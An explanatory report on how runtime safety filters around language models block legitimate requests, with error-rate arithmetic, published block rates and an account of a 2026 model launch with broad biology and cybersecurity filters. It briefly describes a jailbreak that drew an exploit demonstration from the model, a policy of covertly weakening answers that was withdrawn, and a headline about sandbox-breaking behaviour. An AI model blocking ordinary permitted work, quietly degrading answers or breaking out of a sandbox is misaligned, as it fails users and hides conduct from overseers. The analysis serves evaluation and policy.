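# Who bears the cost when AI runtime filters block legitimate requests

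## What does it mean for a runtime filter to block a legitimate request?

Companies that serve large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually add runtime filters. These are automated checks, separate from the main model, that can stop or reroute a request or an answer while the system is in use. They are meant to keep people from getting help with things like weapons and malware, and they also catch many jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. Sometimes a filter stops or reroutes a legitimate request, which is called a wrongful block.

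The provider is the company that runs the model and usually its filters. A deployer is a business that builds a product on a provider's model. The end user is the person whose request the system processes. That person may be a customer of either the deployer or the provider.

### The path of a request

Suppose a nursing student asks a study app how botulinum toxin paralyses a muscle. This is a textbook question, but it names a deadly poison. The app's maker, a deployer, sends the question to a provider's servers, where an input filter checks it.

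AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the manual for the filters that Amazon's cloud business offers to deployers, describes what happens next. If the input filter blocks the request, the system discards any work the model has done and returns a prepared message. If the input passes, an output filter checks the model's answer. If the answer fails, the system either masks the sensitive parts or replaces the whole answer with a prepared message. An answer that passes reaches the app unchanged. So the input filter can block the student's question, or the output filter can block a good answer to it.

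The output check can run while the model is still writing its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which reads the answer so far together with the question. First, a calculation on the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, scores every exchange. In a trial on live traffic, this stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier that takes more compute. The system then combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is above a threshold. The filter can therefore stop an answer partway through, and in *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers, Anthropic tells them to discard the partial text when that happens.

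Filters can check more points when the model acts as an agent, meaning it searches, opens files or operates other software. Microsoft lists four for the agents on its Foundry platform: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. A filter may therefore allow the student's question but flag a web page that the agent fetched to answer it. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns users that the checks cover memory, files and search results as well as the latest message, so text that the user never typed can set off a block.

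Deployers can add their own filters. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters that Uber runs around a customer-facing agent, one before the agent and one after it. A request in a product like this may have to pass filters from two different companies, and a customer who sees an apology on the screen has no obvious way to tell which company's filter produced it.

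Some providers use a fallback, which sends the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The student then gets an answer, though it may be worse. This still counts as a block because the filter kept the request from the model the student chose.

### A filter's block and a model's refusal

The question can also fail because the main model declines it, which is called a refusal. Providers train their models to decline some requests. A filter's block comes from a separate and usually much smaller system, and it may stop a request that the main model would have answered.

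Users often cannot tell a filter's block from a model's refusal. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when its filters stop reasonable requests, people experience this "as a model refusing". Developers get only slightly more information. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) distinguish blocks from refusals but explain that both reach the customer's software under the same label, "refusal". An extra field can name the category of filter that fired, but it can be empty.

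Outsiders have to guess from a refusal's wording whether it came from a filter or from the model itself. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about political figures and sorted the refusals into error messages, identical stock phrases that recurred across quite different questions, and individually worded replies. They assumed that the first two came from filters and the third from the model's training. That seems a sensible rule of thumb, but they could not look inside the systems to check it.

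Treating a filter's block as the model's own response can badly distort a measurement. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave 25 models 600 harmless logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1 on the 14 puzzles it answered, but its average over all 600 was 0.023, the lowest of the 25, because every blocked puzzle counted as zero. Eisner marks such rows as lower bounds, but a reader who saw only the ranking would conclude that the model could not do logic puzzles. Other studies combine filter blocks and model refusals on purpose. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, records a provider's filter block as a refusal. That is reasonable for measuring whether a biologist gets an answer, but it doesn't help identify which part of the system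 to fix.

The distinction between a filter's block and a model's refusal is also becoming less clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company trained the model so that its refusals can become more cautious for users flagged as potentially high risk. The model still makes these refusals, but a judgement about the user has changed its threshold for refusing.

### Counting the errors

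Four percentages describe how a filter goes wrong, and people often confuse them. In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The filter catches 95 of these and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, or about 500.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 500 | 999,400 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 595 | 999,405 | 1,000,000 |

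- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks: 500 of 999,900, or 0.05%.
- The block rate is the share of all requests that it blocks, rightly or wrongly: 595 of 1,000,000, or about 0.06%.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through: 5 of 100, or 5%.
- The share of blocks that are wrong is 500 of 595, or about 84%.

So a filter that allows 99.95% of harmless requests can still be wrong in more than four out of five of its blocks, even when it is working as designed. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so wrongly blocking 0.05% of them produces more blocks than catching 95% of the harmful ones. The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are (the base rate). If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter would catch 950 and still wrongly block about 500, so about 34% of its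 blocks would be wrong. If only 10 were harmful, the share would be about 98%.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for defences against deception. Of 100,000 hypothetical interactions, one in a thousand is an attack. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99.9% of harmless interactions alone is right in only 47.4% of its interventions. The paper adds that the base rate is seldom known precisely and recommends reporting results for a range of plausible values. The same advice applies to AI filters, since a provider can count its blocks exactly but can only estimate how many harmful requests it received.

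The block rate and the false-positive rate are the easiest pair to confuse, and companies do confuse them. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused in their trial, which is a block rate. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the same work, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false-positive rate. When harmful requests are very rare, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher than the block rate, so the summary's looser wording does not make the filter look better than it is. Neither figure gives the share of blocks that are wrong. With a block rate of 0.05%, that share could be anywhere from almost none to almost all, and somebody has to read and label a sample of the blocked requests to estimate it.

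An overall false-positive rate can also hide differences between groups. In the example above, the rate would be 0.05% whether the 500 wrongful blocks fell evenly on everyone or mostly on nurses. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) computes the false-positive rate separately for text related to each of several identity groups and divides it by the rate for the whole dataset. A ratio of 1 means the filter wrongly flags text related to that group as often as text in general, and a ratio of 2 means twice as often.

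These percentages don't show whether a filter is worth having, because that also depends on how serious the harm it prevents is. The filter in the example wrongly blocks about five requests for every harmful one it stops. That seems like too many if the harmful requests are for spam. If they are for instructions to grow a pathogen, wrongly blocking five students does little harm by comparison, even though the students had no say in the decision.

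### Which requests count as legitimate

To use the table, someone has to be able to sort requests into harmful and legitimate ones. This is easy for the student's question and for most other requests. But people disagree about dual-use requests, where the same help could serve a good purpose or a bad one.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner might send the same request for help with that kind of work. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about computer security and argues that rules based on topic alone are too crude. Knowing who is asking and whether they have permission would settle many such cases, but the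 request doesn't contain that information.

Experts can agree on which requests are ambiguous. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three reviewers went through 300 candidate cybersecurity requests and kept 150 that they all agreed on. They labelled 50 as benign, 50 as high-risk and 50 as ambiguous. The ambiguous requests involved a dual-use capability or had an incomplete authorisation or target, and the reviewers considered either limited help or a refusal plausible. If a test labels every request as either "harmful" or "harmless", its false-positive rate will depend on how it labels those 50.

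Anthropic's post on biology divides requests into clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use and clearly harmful. The company deliberately blocks the very likely benign ones, which it calls the "safety margin", to miss fewer harmful requests. It defines a false positive as the filter firing on content outside its intended scope, and dual-use biology is inside that scope. So when the filter stops a virologist with a grant, ethics approval and a deadline, the company counts the block as correct. The definition is coherent, since the filter did what its makers wanted, but the virologist loses as much as if the block had been a mistake.

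Users may also dispute a block when their request did break a rule but they think the rule is wrong. Some of these rules are commercial. One of Anthropic's filter categories covers help with developing competing AI models, which its terms of business restrict, and the company notes that benign machine-learning work can also trigger it. Other rules keep a product to its purpose. Uber's filter can block harmless questions that fall outside the agent's job. For example, a ride-booking assistant may refuse to discuss a rash, as Uber intended. Pal and colleagues count such blocks as correct when they test the filter.

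The rule may also come from a third party, such as a landlord or an employer. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models help people get round rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In cases that didn't call for dangerous knowledge, the models helped 40.4% of the time when there was good reason to set the rule aside, and 7.1% when there was none. So they do distinguish bad rules from good ones, but still don't help in most cases where the user has good reason to get round the rule. These results concern refusals by models rather than filters, but a filter that matches text against a written policy is, if anything, less able to assess whether the policy is a good one.

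From here on, a wrongful block means a block on a harmless request, including one in the safety margin, or on a dual-use request from someone with a good reason to make it. False-positive rates cover only harmless requests unless a source counts differently, so figures for dual-use work are separate. A block that misapplies a rule to a harmless request is wrongful, but one that correctly applies a rule is not, even if the rule is poor or the user dislikes it.

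### The parties and the kinds of cost

Blocking a legitimate request can impose several kinds of costs on the provider, the deployer, the end user and the public, including people who have never used an AI system.

Money is the most visible cost. AWS charges a deployer for the check even when the filter blocks the prompt, and if the filter blocks the answer instead, the deployer pays for both the check and the answer. Providers pay to run their filters and may lose customers who tire of them. Filters can also slow users down even when nothing gets blocked. OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that an extra check can make a response take longer than usual. After a block, the user spends more time rewording the request, trying another product or writing to support.

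With fallback, the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of no answer. That answer may be worse than the stronger model's, but the loss is hard to notice because the user never sees what the stronger model would have written. Exclusion occurs when requests from one field or group of people are blocked so often that the product is useless to them. Anthropic's help page currently does not recommend its Fable models for professional biology research or drug development, so the situation of those researchers is closer to exclusion than to an occasional error.

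The remaining harm comes from requests that the filter should have stopped. In the example, five harmful requests got through. If one of them leads to a cyberattack on a hospital, most of the harm falls on the patients, who are not customers of the provider or the deployer. A looser filter saves the student and the virologist some trouble but puts the patients at more risk. A filter can also harm patients by slowing the developers of a drug they need, and that harm won't appear in any log of blocked requests.

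## How often do deployed filters block harmless requests?

The filters with published figures probably block well under 1% of requests in ordinary traffic, but they can block nearly all requests in a field that the provider has decided to close off. Both were true of Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic launched it in June 2026.

The production figures below all come from Anthropic and describe its own products. They don't apply to filters from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which may cover other subjects and use other thresholds.

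### Three figures from live traffic

The oldest figure, 0.38%, comes from Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, the predecessors of the 2026 filter described above. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) compared how often the model refused with and without a set of filters for dangerous chemistry, using 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic's post on the same work reports was not statistically significant. The figure is the difference between two refusal rates, and the sample was too small to measure it precisely, though people often cite it as the share of traffic that the filters blocked.

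The 0.05% figure for the 2026 version has a much firmer basis. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter silently on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. It flagged one request in 2,000. Measuring a rate this low takes a large volume of traffic, since a sample of 5,000 would contain only two or three flagged requests. A silent run doesn't capture how people react to a block. Someone who rewords a blocked question three times and fails each time adds four blocks to a live count but only one to a silent count.

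Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% block rate directly with the earlier 0.38%, an apparent improvement of more than sevenfold. But their own build of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system blocks about a third less than that. Two intermediate designs blocked less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final design needed far less computing power than either and was harder to jailbreak, so the slightly higher block rate was a reasonable tradeoff.

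These rates also depend partly on the threshold the researchers chose. For several of the designs, they set it so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, the older design refused 0.073% of Anthropic's traffic and one of the intermediate designs refused 0.038%. Two filters with the same refusal rate on one dataset can therefore differ by nearly a factor of two on another.

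The figure for Fable 5 is much larger. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the filters trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). The company said it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

| Published figure | System | Unit | Subjects covered | What Anthropic counted |
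|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | First Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Conversations | Dangerous chemistry | Rise in refusals compared with the unfiltered model |
| 0.05% | Constitutional Classifiers++, December 2025 | Requests | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Requests that the filter would have blocked |
| Under 5% | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Sessions | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Sessions with at least one fallback |

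The figures in the left-hand column can't be compared directly because they use different units and cover filters for different subjects, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic's filters became 100 times stricter in six months. Someone debugging a network tool won't trigger a filter for weapons questions but may trigger one for offensive cybersecurity. None of the figures separates wrongful blocks from correct ones.

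### Converting sessions to requests

The difference in units is the easiest to deal with. Anthropic's help centre says that the checks on Fable 5 run on every user request, so a longer session has more chances to set one off. Suppose that each request has the same probability *p* of a block and that the requests are independent. The chance that a session of *n* requests has no block is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the share of sessions with at least one block is

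*s* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

and therefore

*p* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/*n*).

If a session has 20 requests and 5% of sessions contain a block, the block rate per request is 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%. This rate depends heavily on the average session length, which the announcement does not include.

| Requests per session | If 5% of sessions contain a block, the share of requests blocked is | If 0.05% of requests are blocked, the share of sessions with a block is |
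|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 4.9% |

At 20 requests per session, Fable 5's filters blocked requests at most about five times as often as the 2026 weapons filter. At 100, which is plausible for a long stretch of work with a coding agent, the two rates are the same. So the apparent hundredfold gap could be fivefold or nonexistent, depending on the number of requests per session, which isn't in the launch announcement.

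Blocks are almost certainly not independent, though, because a person who asks one question about viruses usually asks several more, so blocks cluster in the same sessions. If every session had 20 requests, blocks in 5% of sessions could mean anything from 0.25% of requests, with one block per affected session, to 5%, with every request in those sessions blocked. The 0.26% calculated by assuming independence is near the bottom of that range, so it is better read as a low estimate. But Anthropic said *less than* 5%, so the true share of sessions could have been well below that.

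A session rate is arguably closer to what users care about than a request rate. One block in the middle of a two-hour task can spoil all of it, yet in a request rate it is only one blocked request among hundreds. But a session rate doesn't distinguish between someone who was blocked once and someone who was blocked 20 times.

### Changes since the launch

Anthropic has since loosened the filters several times, mostly describing the changes as percentage reductions. In August 2026, it reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early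 testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

The figures for Fable 5.2 also give a rough idea of which blocks are most common. If nearly all the blocks were for cybersecurity or biology, an overall fall of 55% means that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks in that testing were for cybersecurity and a quarter for biology. After the change, biology would account for about a third of the remaining blocks. All three percentages are rounded, so the split could easily be somewhat different, but cybersecurity seems to have been the larger source of blocks.

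Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks. If the share of sessions affected fell in proportion, it would drop from 5% to 0.8%. I would not trust 0.8% as the current rate because of the baseline used to calculate it.

The 60% cut for Fable 5.1 was relative to the filters running on Fable 5 at the time, not the ones it launched with. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after suspending it, the new cybersecurity filter flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one. Some of the later improvement therefore only reversed that increase.

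Anthropic's descriptions of what fell are also inconsistent. It gives the 60% once as a reduction in false positives and once as a reduction in interventions, which include correct blocks. Part of the fall came from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. This change lets security engineers get more done, but it doesn't mean the filter recognises harmless requests more accurately. The 85% figure for biology is also inconsistent, since the August post applies it to biology-related fallbacks in general, while the Fable 5.1 announcement applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

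Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 says that the model's cybersecurity filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

### Near-total blocking in one field

An average can hide extreme differences between groups. Suppose 2% of sessions involve biology, and the filter blocks all of them and no others. The provider can truthfully report that 98% of sessions have no fallback, even though a biology teacher who uses the product for work never gets an answer.

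Something close to this happened at Fable 5's launch. Anthropic says it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, for reasons covered in the next section. The figure of under 5% of sessions comes from the same launch. Both can be true because most people were using the model for something other than biology.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated page on a personal website, reports a test by an anonymous outsider using MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects and sent each one separately through Claude Code, asking for only the letter of the answer. A script counted a block whenever Claude Code returned an error about Anthropic's usage policy. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions when tested the same way.

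| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0% |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses detect chemicals. Neither answer has an obvious harmful use.

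The method is simple and mostly sound. Opus 4.8 answered every question, so the test software and the wording of the prompt cannot by themselves explain the blocks. Classifying the outcomes needed no human judgement, and the tester describes a script that others could rerun. But the test was a single run with only 15 questions per subject. Based on 95% confidence intervals, the true block rate for similar questions could be as low as about 78% in biology, where all 15 were blocked, and as high as about 22% in subjects where none were.

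The page's most striking claim, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, rests on a gap of four questions. If the two rates were equal, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The evidence for a broader difference between subjects is much stronger. The filter blocked 43 of the 60 questions in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. This difference also fits Anthropic's account of how it had set the filter.

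The overall figure of 36% is of limited use because it is an average over eight subjects that the tester picked, half of them close to what the filter targets. With the same filter, more philosophy questions would have lowered the figure and more biology questions would have raised it.

The result for computer security is more surprising because Anthropic's billing guide for developers said that Fable 5 would fall back on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. If that had been literally true, all 15 computer security questions would have failed. The cybersecurity filter probably responded to operational work, such as writing an exploit, but not to textbook concepts. This fits the launch announcement, which describes the filter as covering exploitation and offensive tasks. A student revising for a security exam may therefore have had no trouble with a filter that repeatedly stopped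 a professional tester.

Other outside tests also found rates far above the average. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. Similarly, a filter on Fable 5.1 blocked nearly all of the EnigmaForge logic puzzles. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Anthropic trains its input filters to block text resembling ciphers. The disguised puzzles may have looked enough like ciphers to trigger the filter, though the published results don't confirm this. Filters respond mainly to how a request looks, so they can block harmless requests that look unusual.

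### The same prompts on three platforms

All the evidence so far concerns one provider, but Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compares the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells products for protecting AI systems and so has some interest in finding fault with built-in filters.

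The researchers assembled 1,000 harmless prompts from four public datasets: requests for pictures, general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and Python code to review. They added some harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about what a "kill switch" is. They also used 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked before. They ran the same underlying model on every platform, with every safety filter on and at its strictest level. They finished before 10 March 2025, so the filters they tested are now well over a year old.

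| | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter | Jailbreak prompts blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 65 of 123 (53%) |
| Platform 2 | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 112 of 123 (91%) |
| Platform 3 | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) | 114 of 123 (92%) |

Platform 1 blocked one harmless prompt, Platform 2 blocked six, and Platform 3 blocked 131. This comparison is cleaner than any between the production figures because each filter was tested on the same prompts and every block of a harmless prompt was an error. Chance could explain the difference between one block and six, but not the difference between six and 131.

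Platform 3's stricter filter stopped only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2's but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. A better filter can therefore catch nearly as many attacks with far fewer wrongful blocks. Platform 1 blocked very few harmless prompts, but its input filter missed almost half of the attacks.

Unit 42 found that all three platforms wrongly blocked code review requests. These accounted for the one harmless prompt that Platform 1 blocked and all six that Platform 2 blocked. One blocked request involved an ordinary script for plotting complex data in two or three dimensions. The researchers suggest that the filters misclassify certain keywords or formats in code as an attack. That seems plausible and matches complaints about debugging requests on Fable 5 a year later.

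On Platform 3, however, mathematics questions accounted for 95 of the 131 blocks. Code review accounted for 25, and the other 11 were general-knowledge questions and prompts about images. The filter there must therefore have some fault besides over-blocking code. The study supports the claim that code review is a common trigger, but not that it causes most wrongful blocks on every platform.

Across the three platforms, input filters, which check prompts before the model responds, blocked 138 harmless prompts, while output filters blocked two harmless answers. Output filtering was easier in this test because the model's answers to harmless prompts were clearly harmless.

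Because these figures come from strict settings, they are limited evidence about real products. A deployer can usually choose a looser level, and would have good reason to if its customers kept getting errors on their algebra homework. The 13.1% is best read as the rate a deployer could get with every filter at its strictest setting.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Some tests consist almost entirely of difficult cases. The best known is XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and 200 unsafe counterparts. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a filter that blocked nothing would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

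Researchers originally built XSTest to study refusals by models, but the same prompts can test a filter. Block rates on such a test are usually much higher than on ordinary traffic because it uses harmless prompts chosen for being easy to misjudge, which are rare in real traffic. Suppose that one harmless request in 1,000 resembles these prompts, and that a filter blocks 20% of those and 0.01% of other harmless requests. It would block 20% of the test prompts but only about 0.03% of all harmless requests. Quoting the 20% as the chance that a customer's harmless request gets blocked would overstate it by a factor of more than 600.

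A low refusal rate can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues compared filters that were each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. One filter, which reads the main model's internal activity, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the others. The WildChat rate alone would not have shown this difference, which a chemist would have noticed.

Difficult prompts are also an efficient way to find faults. At a block rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 250 requests would usually contain no blocks, so it would not show which kinds of request the filter gets wrong. Testing 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can show whether the filter wrongly blocks violent figures of speech, historical questions or the names of drugs. Developers can then fix the fault and run the test again. Public tests lose some of this value with age, since developers can train filters on the test prompts.

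A good score on general tests of harmless requests that look harmful is weak evidence of how a specialised filter will perform. On its launch day, Fable 5 blocked the question about giraffes but might well have allowed one about killing a Python process. A school deciding whether to use a model for biology lessons would learn more from testing it on 100 of its own pupils' questions than from XSTest or a provider's average block rate over all traffic.

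## Why do providers block requests they expect to be harmless?

Providers block requests they expect to be harmless because they think letting one harmful request through is far worse than blocking a harmless one. But the provider makes that decision, while the people whose requests it blocks bear most of the burden.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful. Letting a harmful request through costs *L*, and blocking a harmless one costs *B*. On average, letting this request through costs *pL* and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

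*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

As an invented example, let *B* be 1 and *L* be 999. The threshold is then 1/1,000, or 0.1%. Of 1,000 requests exactly at this threshold, 999 are harmless. Blocking them all causes a total loss of 999, the same as missing the one harmful request. So a filter can follow the rule perfectly and still be wrong about nearly every request it blocks near the threshold.

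Both losses are differences between the outcome with a block and the outcome without one. When a blocked request falls back to a weaker model, the user loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers. If that difference is 0.2 instead of 1, the threshold drops to about 0.02%, so a provider that offers fallback has a reason to block more. *L* can also shrink. If any free model would give an attacker the same help, a block prevents almost no harm and is hard to justify.

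No provider can apply the rule literally. A filter's score is not a reliable probability, harmful requests are too rare for a provider to distinguish a 0.1% chance of harm from a 0.01% chance with any confidence, and nobody knows how much harm would come from helping someone make a pathogen. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds using a 0.1% refusal rate, but that figure is the share of requests blocked, while the 0.1% in the example is a probability of harm. The rule is more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold when the harm from a mistake changes.

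### Whose costs the provider feels

A student's lost hour affects the provider only if the student complains or leaves. If only a tenth of *B* but all of *L* affects the provider, its own threshold for blocking is 0.1/(0.1 + 999), or about 0.01%.

If 10,000 requests each have a 0.05% chance of being harmful, which is between the two thresholds, about five of them are harmful. Letting them all through costs 5 × 999, or 4,995. Blocking them all costs 9,995, but the provider bears only about 1,000 of that. The provider therefore saves money by blocking them, although everyone taken together would be better off if it let them through. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an external cost.

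The GDELT Project deploys language models to summarise and classify news from around the world. Its *A Vision For The Future Of LLM Trust & Safety* argues that vendors block too much because harmful output can damage a vendor's reputation and perhaps lead to a lawsuit, while refusing does the vendor almost no harm. The project reports that filters blocked news stories about discrimination, minority religions and LGBTQ+ people. The page gives no counts, so it illustrates the incentive but doesn't show how many requests vendors block because of it.

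The assumption that a provider loses almost nothing by refusing is weak, because customers can leave and a heavily filtered model looks worse next to its rivals. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a broader test. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those that its filters sent to Opus 4.8, for a combined 22.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so Fable 5 would probably have trailed it slightly even if no tasks had been diverted.

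Public complaints can also move a provider quickly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Anthropic dropped a policy of quietly weakening answers about frontier AI development within about a day of launch. The company kept the restriction but made it visible, and warned of more false positives. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust and can't be as narrow as a hidden one.

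The other half of the calculation is also partly external, since the victims of misuse bear most of *L*. The provider feels some of it through lawsuits, regulation and its reputation. With the same invented costs, its threshold depends on how much of each it feels:

| Share of *B* the provider feels | Share of *L* the provider feels | Provider's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.1% |
| A tenth | All | 0.01% |
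| A tenth | A tenth | 0.1% |
| A tenth | A hundredth | 1% |

A provider that bears a tenth of each cost chooses the same threshold as one that bears both in full. In the last row, the provider ignores a larger share of the harm than of the inconvenience, so it blocks too little. The external-cost argument therefore shows only that a provider may choose the wrong threshold. Whether that threshold is too strict depends on which cost the provider ignores more, which probably varies by subject. Providers have an incentive to block too many requests for jokes, because an offensive joke embarrasses them more than it hurts the public, and too few requests about pathogens, because a pathogen could do far more damage than any company could pay for.

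### Fable 5 from June to August 2026

Anthropic made this tradeoff in public with Fable 5, and revised it twice within two months.

In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It released the model to the public on 9 June 2026, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted partners. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes certain requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

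Anthropic says it made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin catches more harmful requests and also works as a buffer, because someone who gets slightly past the filter gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

In biology and chemistry, the filter covered most requests. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they outperformed models built specifically for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy developers need that ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

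On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CyberScoop reported that the administration was alarmed by claims from Amazon and another researcher that they had jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. Officials reasoned that if American researchers could do it, so could foreign adversaries.

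Anthropic played down the danger. It said Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and another company's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had only got the model to do routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

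Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity filter. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the filter stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

If Anthropic was right about the technique, blocking it prevented very little harm, since weaker models could do the same work. The threshold rule would then have favoured leaving the filter alone. But Anthropic had gone nearly three weeks without its best public model because of the jailbreak, so it had a strong reason to tighten the filter anyway. The company may have borne a larger share of *L* than the public did, and the tighter filter partly affected programmers with harmless requests. Officials who thought foreign adversaries could do more with the jailbreak would estimate a higher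 *L* and judge the new filter more favourably.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new filter that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform first. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, so people could get different results for the same question depending on where they accessed the model.

### Releasing early with a broad filter

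Anthropic defends the broad biology filter by arguing that holding the model back until the filter was more precise would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. The August update came 59 days after launch, which fits that estimate, though the suspension took up about a third of that time.

Launching early with the broad filter left almost nobody worse off than a delay would have. If Anthropic had waited, a biology teacher would have spent those two months using Opus 4.8. With the filter, the teacher's biology questions still went to Opus 4.8, but the teacher could use Fable 5 for other work. An early launch can also help Anthropic fix the filter sooner, because it keeps 30 days of traffic partly to find and reduce false positives.

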